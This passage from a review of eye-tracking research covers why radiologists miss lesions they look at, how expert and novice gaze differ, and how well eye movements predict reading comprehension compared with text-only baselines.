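The reviewer and Nartker's team also disagreed about the 204 people who were most certain that they had noticed nothing. This group still did better than chance at locating the line. But 18 of them were also highly confident about which side it was on, and 14 of those 18 were right. The reviewer suspected that these people had misunderstood the confidence scale, and expected the effect to vanish without the 14. Nartker's team argued that a person can coherently be sure that they saw nothing, and also sure that if there was something, it was on the left. The result for this subgroup looks fragile because it may depend on those 14 people, but the main finding doesn't rely on it.

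These experiments can't show what happened to the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla, because the red line appeared away from where people were looking. A second reviewer asked whether a radiologist who denied seeing the gorilla but guessed the correct lung should count as having seen it. Nartker's team claims only that some sensitivity remains, whether or not it is conscious. Even that would make it harder to infer processing from attention, since a person can take in part of what is there and still report nothing.

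### How the errors change with the type of image

The 30%, 25% and 45% split comes from chest X-rays, and the split differs for other images. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, describes several different splits.

| Task | Pattern of misses |
|---|---|
| Nodules on chest X-rays | Decision errors most common |
| Nodules on chest CT | Relatively few decision errors |
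| Virtual flight through the colon | Mostly recognition errors, almost no search errors |
| Calcium specks in 3D breast scans | Search and recognition errors about equal |
| Masses in 3D breast scans | Mostly recognition errors |

On an X-ray, ribs and blood vessels overlap the nodule, so a reader can stare at it and remain unsure. CT shows the tissue in slices, which makes a nodule easier to identify once found. But CT also gives the reader far more images to search, and Wu and Wolfe suspect that this raises the share of misses that are search errors. That share also varies with how readers scroll through the slices.

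People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. At most about 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer. Lesions are usually much more common in eye-tracking experiments, so these experiments may understate how often radiologists in screening programmes never look at the lesion.

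In reviews of real mistakes, 60–80% of errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist failed to identify a visible abnormality, and 20–40% are cognitive, meaning that the radiologist identified it but misjudged its significance, according to Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016). This seems to conflict with Kundel's 45% decision errors, but the reviewers behind Brady's figures had no gaze recordings. If a radiologist stared at a nodule for two seconds and left it out of the report, a reviewer would probably call the error perceptual, while under Kundel's rule it would count as a decision error.

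### Images with more than one lesion

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another in the same image. The traditional name for this is "satisfaction of search", because radiologists supposedly felt satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking. Many psychologists now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses".

Gaze recordings counted against the original explanation. In one chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe cite, very few of these misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that in another, radiologists had fixated about 90% of the targets they missed. In some abdominal X-ray examinations, however, the reader usually hadn't looked where the missed target was.

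Alternatively, the first finding may use up attention and memory that the radiologist needs for the next one. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, people miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears once they have found it. They are also prone to miss a second target, even while looking at it, if their eyes land on it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after landing on the first.

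Newer evidence partly revives the idea that people miss a second target because they stop searching early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, had 60 people without medical training look for faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Participants found 58% of the hard-to-see faces that appeared alone, but only 48% of the same faces when the picture also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they gave up after 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one, and after 16.5 seconds if the hard face was the only one there. People who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to show a smaller drop in detection.

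Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment, and their detection rate fell from 69% to 50%. Hollingworth and colleagues didn't track eye movements, so we can't tell how many of the missed faces people had looked at. The researchers also cite an earlier CT study in which adding a nodule barely changed the total reading time. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, so they can search part of a scan more hastily even when the total time is similar.

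### What a dwell cut-off can't separate

Adamo and colleagues argue that a single cut-off may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. A radiologist might recognize a bright spot in 200 milliseconds, decide that it is harmless, and move on after 400. Under the cut-off, this would count as a recognition error. Another might stare at a faint nodule behind a rib for a second without recognizing it, which would count as a decision error.

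One group of researchers tried to avoid the problem by having radiologists talk through their search of chest X-rays. If a radiologist mentioned an abnormality and dismissed it, that was evidence of a decision. This measure classified fewer of the second-target misses as decision errors, and more as recognition errors, than dwell time had. But talking reduced the number of misses, so it probably changed how the radiologists searched.

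Some evidence still supports separating recognition from decision. In a follow-up to the 1978 study, fixations longer than 300 milliseconds didn't improve recognition but did make decisions more accurate, as we would expect if readers recognize a nodule first and take longer to judge it. This supports two stages, but not a boundary at 600 milliseconds. Another study found no relation between a nodule's features and how long readers looked at it, which weakens Adamo's objection for nodules. However, that study had only three readers and didn't cover other abnormalities.

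The finding that radiologists look at many of the lesions they miss depends on how close to a lesion a fixation must be to count as a look, not on the 600-millisecond cut-off. Researchers have also used long dwell on unreported spots to show radiologists which places to reconsider, and this can be useful without a theory of what the reader was thinking. A radiologist who spent three seconds on a spot and left it out of the report has a reason to look again, whether they failed to recognize a nodule or recognized one and wrongly dismissed it.

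## How expert and novice gaze differ

Radiologists look at many of the lesions they miss, so skill must involve more than looking in the right place. But experts' eyes do move differently from novices', and researchers have used the differences to explain how experts search, design training, and build software that estimates a reader's experience.

Van der Gijp and colleagues reviewed 22 articles on eye tracking in radiology, published between 1994 and 2015, with 526 observers in total. The table shows how many studies found a significant difference in each direction.

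| Measure | Lower in experts | Higher in experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 10 | 0 |
| Time to first fixation on the abnormality | 6 | 0 |
| Total number of fixations | 4 | 0 |
| Dwell on the abnormality | 3 | 3 |
| Length of saccades | 1 | 2 |
| Image coverage | 2 | 2 |

Speed is the most consistent difference. Novices and lay people generally spent 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as experts on an image. Experts' gaze typically reached the abnormality within 2 seconds on mammograms and CT scans, and after about 3 seconds on chest X-rays. Novices usually took 1.5 to 2 times as long to reach it.

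However, the counts leave out studies that found no significant difference, including three for viewing time alone. The studies were also small, with an average of about 24 observers per article and a minimum of five.

### Why experts sometimes look longer and sometimes less

Differences in the task probably explain the even split on dwell time. Readers only had to detect the abnormality in the three studies where experts looked at it for less time than novices, but they also had to interpret it in the three where experts looked for longer.

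An expert who only has to detect lesions can quickly decide that something is abnormal and move on to the rest of the image, but one who also has to make a diagnosis stays to examine the lesion's features. Novices can't do that if they haven't recognized the lesion as abnormal, which may be why the difference was largest for subtle lesions.

The type of lesion probably doesn't account for the reversal, because studies of fractures and studies of strokes each found results in both directions. But van der Gijp's team proposed the task as the explanation after seeing the results. Even if the task made no difference, three studies of each kind would divide this neatly by chance about one time in ten. None of the six studies tested the explanation directly by giving the same readers the same images under both instructions.

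A 2025 study of eye doctors by Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, *The Effect of Experience on Visual Search Patterns in Retinal Imaging Analysis*, fits the pattern. In it, 25 doctors, five at each of five levels of training, diagnosed images of the retina. The attending physicians, who are fully trained specialists, were right 96% of the time, and the most junior residents were right 53% of the time. The attendings looked at the lesion for an average of 19 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the junior residents.

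The attendings also covered more of the image, 49% compared with 15%. Chest X-ray studies have found the opposite. *Systematic viewing in radiology* (Kok and colleagues, 2016) tested 30 people and found that students covered 63% of the image, residents 58% and radiologists 50%. Accuracy rose from 75% for students to 91% for radiologists. But all five X-rays were normal, so accuracy only meant not raising false alarms. The experiment didn't test whether the radiologists would have missed a lesion in the half they didn't cover.

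Some measurements in the retinal study can't be right as reported. Gupta and colleagues give a maximum fixation length of 220 milliseconds, yet the junior residents' fixations averaged 310. The average saccades were about a tenth of a degree or less, which is no larger than the tracker's measurement noise. The coverage figures are safer because they don't depend on how the software defines a fixation. The paper also reports correlations above 0.9 between experience and several gaze measures, but each is calculated from five points, one average per level of training, which hides all the variation among doctors at the same level.

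### A first impression followed by a detailed search

The leading account of expert search in radiology is the global-focal model. A reader first forms a quick impression of the whole image, including where something may be wrong, then moves their eyes there for a slower, detailed check. Experts supposedly form a better first impression because they take in a wider area around the point of fixation and know more about where abnormalities occur. The brief-exposure experiments described earlier suggest that readers do form such an impression.

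If the model is right, experts should reach the lesion sooner, make fewer and longer eye movements (saccades), and cover less of the image. Van der Gijp's counts support faster arrival and fewer fixations, but the results for saccade length and coverage are mixed. On CT scans with enlarged lymph nodes, for example, experts made shorter saccades than novices, probably because they knew that such nodes cluster near a diseased organ and looked for them there.

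The order of fixations is more direct evidence. In a mammography study, the best readers typically jumped straight to the cancer, circled the rest of the image, and then jumped to the same cancer in the second view. In a chest X-ray study, the most experienced radiologists described starting with an overall impression, while the least experienced described checking one small area after another. That study had only five participants, and people don't report their own gaze reliably, but the recording supported the least experienced radiologist's account.

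Two other theories could explain why experts look where they do. One is that knowledge stored in long-term memory lets experts process what they see faster, so their fixations should be shorter. The other is that experts learn to ignore irrelevant information. For example, untrained people spend a lot of time on the heart in a chest X-ray because it stands out, while experts spend most of their time on the lungs.

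Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, tested all three theories by combining the results of 73 samples from sport, medicine, transport and other fields. They expressed each difference between experts and novices as a correlation between being an expert and scoring high on the measure.

| Measure | Correlation with expertise | Samples |
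|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 46 |
| Fixations on relevant areas | 0.53 | 8 |
| Fixations on irrelevant areas | −0.31 | 3 |
| Time to first fixation on a relevant area | −0.31 | 7 |
| Length of saccades | 0.30 | 8 |
| Average length of a fixation | −0.09 | 44 |
| Total number of fixations | −0.04 | 43 |

Experts' fixations were barely shorter than novices', which gives little support to the theory that experts process information faster. The other two theories have better support, but from far fewer samples. The average correlation between expertise and number of fixations was near zero, but the correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Experts made many more fixations than novices in some studies and many fewer in others.

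Only 11 of the 73 expert samples came from medicine, with about eight experts in each, so the balance of evidence may be different in that field. In *The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance*, Brams, Ziv and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 studies. In most fields, the best-supported theory was that experts ignore irrelevant information, but in medicine it was that they form a wider first impression. They also warned that a theory can look strong in a field because researchers there mostly measured what it predicts.

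### Scanners and drillers

A CT scan is a stack of slices, so a reader can't take it in at a glance. According to *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents*, readers seem to form their first impression by scrolling back and forth through more than half of the slices. They then study what they noticed by scrolling through fewer slices at a time.

In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues recorded radiologists searching chest CT scans for nodules and distinguished two strategies. "Scanners" search across a whole slice before moving to the next. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then move to another part and repeat.

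Drillers covered more of the lung than scanners and found more nodules. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* suggests that drilling makes nodules easier to tell from blood vessels, because a nodule pops in and out of view as the reader scrolls. But practice could also explain why drillers found more. They read about 45 chest CT scans a week and scanners about 20, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*.

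In *Characteristics of expert search behavior in volumetric medical image interpretation*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) studied 50 radiologists of widely varying experience. Drilling and covering more of the lung were both associated with better accuracy, even after the researchers adjusted for experience. Experience was unrelated to coverage, saccade length, search time or how soon the eyes reached a nodule, so the gaze patterns that distinguish experts on flat images didn't distinguish them on CT. Van der Gijp's table blurs the difference between experience and accuracy, because its two CT studies that linked expertise to higher coverage actually measured performance.

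In *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (Rubin, Roos and colleagues, 2014), 13 radiologists read 40 CT scans containing artificial nodules. As noted earlier, they searched only 26% of the lung tissue, but that tissue contained 75% of the nodules. A randomly chosen quarter of the lung would have contained about a quarter of them. Knowing where nodules usually occur can't explain the difference, because the researchers placed them at random. The radiologists probably noticed many of the nodules in their peripheral vision and then looked at them.

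Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that each radiologist searched tissue containing between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules. They found between 47 and 114, so even the most successful reader missed more than a quarter of the 157.

### Identifying experts, predicting answers and explaining accuracy

Most of these studies compare groups of people. Their results can seem to support three different claims, and each claim needs its own kind of test.

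| Claim | Study that would test it |
|---|---|
| Gaze can identify who is an expert | Predict the experience of readers whose gaze the program has never seen |
| Gaze can predict which answers are right | Compare the same reader's right and wrong answers |
| Expert gaze makes people more accurate | Assign readers at random to different ways of looking, then compare their accuracy |

In *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*, Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish faculty radiologists from trainees. Their method splits each recording into time segments, lays a grid over the chest X-ray, and counts the fixations in each square during each segment. With three segments and a 3-by-3 grid, the classifiers receive 27 counts per reading.

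In the first experiment, several classifiers reached an AUROC of 1 or very close to it. But the experiment included only one faculty member and one trainee, who each read 55 X-rays, so the classifiers may have told them apart by differences other than experience.

With four faculty members and four trainees, the best AUROC fell to 0.82. Simpler measures, such as viewing time and the number of fixations, reached 0.76. The researchers tested the classifiers on held-out individual readings but describe no test on new readers. A classifier could therefore do well by learning each person's viewing habits. This is a real risk, because Kardan's program was worse at identifying students' tasks when trained only on other students. Martinez's team also tried many grid sizes and time segments and chose the best-performing settings, which tends to inflate scores.

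A better test would leave all of one reader's recordings out of training, predict that reader's experience, and repeat this for each reader. With eight readers, that would give only eight predictions. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that gaze predicts right answers, because the classifiers learned to predict job titles and had no information about where the abnormalities were.

### Why differences between people don't predict answers

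A gaze pattern can be typical of experts without showing which of their answers are right. In a made-up example, an expert and a novice each read 100 X-rays. The expert usually looks at the lesion quickly and gets 90 right, while the novice usually takes longer to look at it and gets 50 right.

| Reader | Right after a quick look | Right after a slow look |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
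| Novice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both together | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

For each reader separately, a quick look makes no difference. It seems to be a good sign only when we pool the readings, because a reader who looked quickly was probably the expert, which we may already know.

Gegenfurtner's correlations leave the same gap. Expertise had a correlation of 0.45 with accuracy and 0.53 with fixations on relevant areas. Even if both figures came from the same people, the correlation between those fixations and accuracy could lie anywhere in this range:

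0.45 × 0.53 ± √((1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.53²)) ≈ 0.24 ± 0.76

The correlation between looking at relevant areas and accuracy could be anywhere from −0.52 to almost 1, so we can't tell from the two correlations with expertise whether people who look more at those areas are more or less accurate.

Other correlations are also easy to mistake for evidence about accuracy. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 studies with 573 participants. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a set of traces. In four studies that allowed the comparison, experts were more accurate than the least experienced readers by a median of 35 percentage points.

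The review cites correlations of 0.81 and 0.67 in a passage on gaze and diagnostic performance, but neither involves accuracy. According to its table, the 0.81 is between the number of fixations and how long they lasted, and the 0.67 is between how soon people first looked at a lead and how long they looked at it in total.

Another correlation in the review, −0.81, is between the time people took to interpret the ECGs and their scores. In that trial of 33 people, those who were faster tended to score higher. But this again compares different people, and those who know more may be both faster and more accurate. It doesn't show that a given person's faster answers were more likely to be right.

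Other ECG studies in the review compared the gaze of people who answered correctly with that of people who answered incorrectly. In one with 31 participants, people who interpreted an ECG correctly moved their eyes between the leads differently from those who got it wrong, but only for 5 of the 11 ECGs. Professionals were right more often than students, so part of the difference in gaze may reflect experience.

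Two sports studies in the review by Brams and colleagues come closer to the right design. In one, eight international badminton players and eight novices had to return serves after their view of the serve was cut off. Both groups looked at the server's racket more on the trials they got right. This is some evidence, from only 16 people, that gaze can predict whether an individual answer is right.

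In the other study, 30 gymnastics judges looked for errors in video clips. Novice and national-level judges looked longer at the errors they reported than at those they missed, while international judges looked at both for about the same time. Looking time was therefore a clue to which errors a judge had noticed only for the less skilled judges. Radiologists searching for lung nodules also spent a similar total time looking at the nodules they reported and those they missed.

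### Whether expert gaze causes accuracy

Almost all the radiology studies that van der Gijp's team reviewed compared existing groups at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effect of gaze from the effect of everything else that experts have learned. Detection may also guide gaze, since an expert may notice a lesion through covert attention before their eyes move to it.

Williams's adjustment for experience strengthens the case for drilling through CT scans, but it accounts only for years of experience and the number of chest scans read per week. More careful or more talented radiologists may prefer to drill. To find out whether drilling itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign radiologists to drill or scan. Only one study in van der Gijp's review randomly assigned people to different ways of searching, and those who learned to search systematically did not become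 more accurate.

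## Whether eye movements reveal what a reader has understood

People reading a page of English all move their eyes roughly left to right and top to bottom, so the path their eyes take does little to distinguish those who understood the page from those who didn't. Reading researchers concentrate on how long the eyes stay on each word, which words they skip, and how often they go back. These measures respond to language within a fraction of a second, so reading is where gaze should reveal understanding if it does so anywhere.

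### What controls the eyes in reading

People look longer at long words, at rare words, and at words they wouldn't have expected from the context. They often skip words that are common and predictable. Researchers measure unpredictability as surprisal, using the probability that a language model gives to the word:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. A hard word can also lengthen the fixation on the next word, an effect researchers call spillover.

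Readers sometimes have to go back to correct a misreading. In the made-up sentence "As the guest ate the soup boiled over", most people at first take the soup to be what the guest ate, and discover the mistake at "boiled". Suppose a reader fixates on "boiled" for 240 milliseconds and again for 160, jumps back to "ate" for 260, returns to "boiled" for 210, and then moves on. Researchers can describe this sequence in several ways.

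| Measure for "boiled" | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-fixation duration | The first fixation only | 240 ms |
| Gaze duration | Fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 400 ms |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word | 610 ms |
| Go-past time | All fixations from first reaching the word until moving past it | 870 ms |

Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension* that first-fixation and gaze duration mostly reflect early processing, such as recognizing the word. Total reading time and go-past time also reflect later processing, such as fitting the word into the sentence. The jump back to "ate" is a regression. Regressions make up about 10% to 15% of saccades in reading and are more common in difficult texts.

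The effects of word properties are reliable but tiny in any single fixation. In *Exploring Temporal Dynamics Underlying Eye Gaze, EEG, and Text Characteristics*, Caruso, Moulder and colleagues (2026) recorded 116 students reading about research methods and analysed 252,795 fixations. The partial correlation with fixation length was about 0.02 for a word's surprisal and about −0.02 for its frequency, so each explained about 0.04% of the variation. This is far below Just and Carpenter's 72%, partly because Caruso and colleagues analysed single fixations rather than averages over readers, and controlled for several other measures.

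### Difficult texts and confused readers

Hard texts produce more fixations, longer fixations and more regressions. This pattern suggests that the text is difficult, but a reader can still understand a difficult text. Someone who stops at "boiled" and goes back may be correcting the mistaken belief that the guest ate the soup, which someone who reads straight on may keep.

Some evidence supports the idea that rereading repairs comprehension. Mézière and colleagues describe an experiment in which children who spent longer rereading the ambiguous part of a sentence answered questions about it better. In another experiment, with 50 adults, people who made more regressions tended to understand more. But Southwell, Gregg and colleagues (2020) found no significant association between regressions and comprehension scores in three larger groups (*What Eye Movements Reveal About Later Comprehension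 of Long Connected Texts*), and other researchers have found that people who regress more understand less.

A regression suggests that the reader noticed a problem, but it doesn't reveal whether going back solved it. Skilled readers may also regress less because they make fewer mistakes, which would push the correlation the other way. Theories of reading don't settle the matter because, according to *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, they have developed separately. Some describe how the mind guides the eyes, and others describe how readers build up memory and comprehension.

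### Mindless reading

People sometimes reach the bottom of a page and realize they were thinking about something else. Researchers study this mind wandering by interrupting readers to ask whether their minds were on the text, or by having readers report it when they notice. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that mind wandering takes up 20% to 40% of reading time. Caruso's students, who were reading about topics such as validity and bias, said yes to 47% of the prompts.

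In 2010 Erik Reichle, Andrew Reineberg and Jonathan Schooler published eye-movement recordings of four people reading the whole of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. When the readers' minds wandered, their eyes kept moving along the lines, but their fixations were longer than in normal reading and depended less on the properties of the words. *Spontaneous Cognition and Epistemic Agency in the Cognitive Niche* summarizes this research and reports that the usual effects of word frequency and predictability seem to disappear during mind wandering.

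Suppose an attentive reader fixates common words for 200 milliseconds and rare words for 250, while a mindless reader fixates both for about 250 (these numbers are invented). A gaze heatmap would show the mindless reader's page as warmer, although that reader took in less. The 50-millisecond difference between common and rare words is the sign of attention, and the heatmap doesn't show it. Measuring such a difference takes many fixations, so it can't reveal the moment when someone stopped paying attention.

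According to the cascade model of inattention, the leading explanation for why mind wandering harms comprehension, readers whose minds wander process words less thoroughly, so they understand the sentences, and therefore the whole text, less well. The weaker link between word properties and fixations during mind wandering fits this model, but the other signs of mindless reading are inconsistent. Reichle's team found longer gaze durations on words during mindless reading. According to Mézière and colleagues, another team found shorter ones and three others found no difference. Results for the length of forward saccades also conflict.

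Programs that combine many gaze measures have detected mind wandering better than chance, with accuracies between 59% and 74%. They rely mainly on averages over a stretch of text, and measures for individual words add little. Even a perfect detector would identify only one reason readers fail to understand a page, since someone can concentrate on every word and still not follow the argument.

### Predicting scores on long texts

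Southwell's team tested directly whether gaze predicts comprehension. Three groups of 104, 130 and 147 people read either one text of 6,500 words or up to eight texts of about 1,000 words each, and answered multiple-choice questions roughly half an hour later. The researchers trained regression models on summary measures of gaze from some participants and tested the models on others.

The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.38, 0.36 and 0.37, so the predictions accounted for 13% to 15% of the variation in scores. People who made more and shorter fixations scored higher in all three groups, and a model trained on one group also worked on the others. This is good evidence that some ways of reading go with better comprehension. But the models predicted how well each person did overall, not what the person had understood.

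In *Predicting Reading Comprehension From Eye Gaze*, Gregg and D'Mello trained random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, on data from two earlier studies with 104 and 130 readers. For questions asked after reading, people's predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.37, similar to Southwell's results. But the models were barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55.

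The same predictions can produce both results. As with experts and novices, gaze can show who generally does well without showing which of that person's answers are right. Averaging over many questions also cancels out some of the luck in each.

Gregg and D'Mello also report a much stronger result, an AUROC of 0.88, for questions that people answered during reading, right after the relevant page. Caruso, Peacock and colleagues (2022), in *Going Deep and Far*, doubt that a similar result from D'Mello's laboratory would hold more widely. In that experiment, questions appeared when a program detected possible mind wandering, and all of them asked for facts stated in the text. Readers may have learned to skim for facts they might be asked about, which would tie their gaze unusually closely to their answers.

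Caruso's team designed a broader test in which 147 students read five texts of about 1,000 words each and answered factual questions and questions that required an inference. Some questions came during reading, some after each text, some after all five, and some at least a week later. A random forest received 109 gaze measures per page, along with reading rate, the order of the texts and the eye tracker's calibration error. The comparison program received only reading rate, text order and calibration error.

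The table gives each program's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how reliable the program is when it predicts a right answer, across all thresholds. A program that guessed at random would get a score equal to the share of answers that were right.

| Questions | Guessing | Without gaze measures | With gaze measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, during reading | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
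| Factual, a week or more later | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Inference, during reading | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Inference, a week or more later | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The gaze measures helped at every stage except after each text, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. They helped at least as much a week later as during reading, and as much with inferences as with facts. A neural network given the sequence of fixations performed at chance.

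Calibration error was the third most useful group of measures, although it reflects how well the tracker worked before reading began. Caruso's team suggests that people who can't keep their eyes steady may also be prone to mind wandering. If so, the program was partly using a sign of restlessness unrelated to the text.

The comparison doesn't account for the difficulty of the pages and questions, as Caruso's team acknowledges. A hard page slows everyone down and produces more wrong answers, so a program could use gaze to recognize hard pages without detecting who had understood them.

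### What a program can predict without the reader's eyes

This problem can make gaze look informative when it isn't. Suppose that 100 people read two paragraphs and answer a question about each.

| Paragraph | Reading time for every reader | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 seconds | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | 40 seconds | 50 | 50 |

A program predicts a right answer when someone reads a paragraph for 25 seconds and a wrong answer when they read for 40. It identifies 90 of the 140 right answers (64%) and 50 of the 60 wrong ones (83%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, is 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. But on each paragraph, the people who understood it read for exactly as long as those who didn't, so a program given only which paragraph each person read would also score 74%.

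*Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) was apparently the first study to compare programs that predict comprehension from gaze with a strong program that uses only the text. The data came from OneStop, in which 360 native English speakers read paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. Readers answered one multiple-choice question after each paragraph and couldn't go back to the text. Half of them saw the question before reading the paragraph.

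*OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) describes four answers to each question: one is correct, one misreads the relevant passage, one draws on another part of the paragraph, and one has no support in the text. People who hadn't seen the question in advance answered correctly 81% of the time. A program that always predicted "correct" would therefore be 81% accurate, which is why Shubi's team used balanced accuracy.

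The text-only program was RoBERTa, a language model trained on the paragraphs, the questions and whether other people had answered correctly. For ordinary reading, where people did not see the question first, its balanced accuracy was 58.7%. The best program that also received gaze data reached 59.2%. An older program that used only gaze averages scored 52.2%, and a network that used only the sequence of fixations scored 51.1%.

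Most of the text-only program's success came from questions it had seen other people answer. It scored 63.1% on those questions with new readers, and adding gaze raised this to at most 64.1%. On new texts it scored 54.8%, and the best program with gaze scored 55.5%. When readers had seen the question in advance, the text-only program scored 57.1% overall and the best program with gaze scored 58.0%.

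Shubi's team compared each of the four versions of their own programs with the text-only program in eight settings. Two of the 32 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. Chance alone would produce one or two, but that estimate is rough because the settings overlap.

The evidence for gaze is better when the program predicts which of the four answers a person will choose. In ordinary reading, the text-only program scored 25.2% when both the reader and the text were new to it, compared with 25% for guessing. Three of the four gaze programs scored between 30.4% and 32.9%, significantly better. Gaze therefore seems to carry some information about what a reader took from a paragraph. This may be because a program given the answers can relate each of them to the words the reader looked at.

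### Larger benchmarks and new readers

For *Towards Predicting Reading Comprehension From Gaze Behavior*, Ahn, Kelton and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on the eye movements of 95 people reading four passages from the SAT, the American university entrance test. The best network predicted comprehension with 65% accuracy, compared with 54% for a baseline that ignored gaze. Its accuracy was 64% on new passages but only 41% on new readers. The network had evidently learned habits of particular readers that were misleading for other readers.

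*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for such programs, with data from about 1,500 people. Each program is tested on new readers, new texts, and both at once. The three comprehension datasets are OneStop, the SAT recordings, and the Potsdam Textbook Corpus (PoTeC). For each dataset, the table compares the average AUROC of the text-only program with that of the best of the 12 gaze programs.

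| Dataset | Text only | Best program with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| OneStop | 0.611 | 0.629 |
| SAT passages | 0.559 | 0.574 |
| PoTeC | 0.563 | 0.590 |

The gains are small, and choosing the best of 12 programs after the test exaggerates them. A different program came first each time. Ahn's two networks scored 0.508 and 0.500 when EyeBench retrained them on the SAT passages.

The text-only program depends heavily on having seen the text. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, which use the SAT passages, its AUROC was 0.671 for new readers but 0.437 for new texts. With only four passages to learn from, it probably learned signs of difficulty that didn't apply to a new one. In EyeBench's *PoTeC RC* results, its AUROC fell from 0.625 for new readers to 0.482 for new texts, while a program that used simple gaze averages scored 0.559 on new texts.

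Gaze does better than text here, but the readers in that test weren't new to the program. Researchers can identify people by their eye movements, so a program may recognize a reader who usually answers correctly, just as it may recognize a hard question. When both reader and text were new, the program based on gaze averages scored 0.532 on PoTeC and 0.478 on the SAT passages.

The newest results on this benchmark are only slightly better than guessing. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *LEXIC*, gave a small neural network the sequence of fixations and the length and frequency of each fixated word. On OneStop, the network's AUROC was 0.529 for new texts and 0.554 for new readers. When both were new, it was 0.520, not significantly better than the score of Ahn's retrained network.

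Without word length and frequency, LEXIC's score for new readers fell from 0.554 to 0.521. LEXIC may have used these properties to interpret the fixations, since a reader's response to rare words can be informative, or to recognize passages that other people had found hard. The researchers compared LEXIC only with programs that use gaze, so we can't tell which explanation is right. LEXIC's overall AUROC of 0.542 is well below the 0.611 that EyeBench's text-only program reached.

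Weak programs can't be the whole explanation. One of Ahn's networks scored 0.497 on comprehension in OneStop, but it had the best score in EyeBench at distinguishing readers with dyslexia from typical readers. It scored 83 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing and 50 for the text-only program. Gaze evidently contains a lot of information about how someone reads, even though the same kind of network could extract almost none about whether they understood a paragraph.

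### Why studies disagree

How accurately programs predict readers' answers from eye movements can depend more on when readers see the questions than on which program is used. Mézière and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which 39 students read tutorial slides and answered questions about them. Programs predicted the students' answers with 79% to 89% accuracy when the students saw the questions before or alongside the text. Accuracy was 49% when the students saw the questions only after reading, with the text no longer visible.

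People who know the question can search for the answer, and an eye tracker can record whether they found the right sentence, but finding it takes less than understanding the text. Even so, most programs in OneStop predicted slightly worse when readers saw the question first. The 2014 study used only 18 questions and didn't test its programs on new readers, so its high accuracies may also reflect recognition of particular people or questions.

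Which gaze measures predict comprehension also depends on the test. In an earlier experiment by Mézière's group, 79 adults took three standard tests, and different measures predicted the scores on each.

| Test | Task | Best predictors |
|---|---|---|
| YARC | Read passages silently, then answer open questions with the text available | Reading speed, skipping, gaze duration, go-past time |
| GORT-5 | Read passages aloud, then answer open questions without the text | Average fixation, saccade length, first-fixation duration, total reading time |
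| WRAT-4 | Read sentences silently and supply a missing word | Reading speed, skipping, regressions |

No measure strongly predicted all three. Some of the difference is expected, because reading aloud forces the eyes to keep pace with the voice. But comprehension tests also agree poorly with one another. In Caruso's 2022 experiment, the correlations between people's scores on the eight sets of questions averaged only 0.23. Each set had about ten questions, so luck strongly affected the scores, and no program could have predicted them accurately.

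Lucky guesses are a less convincing explanation for the poor results on OneStop. In ordinary reading, people chose the option with no support in the text for only 2.7% of their answers. If people who guess blindly choose each option equally often, no more than about 11% of answers were blind guesses, and no more than about 3% were right by luck. The small number of wrong answers may be a bigger obstacle, because it leaves programs few examples of failure to learn from.

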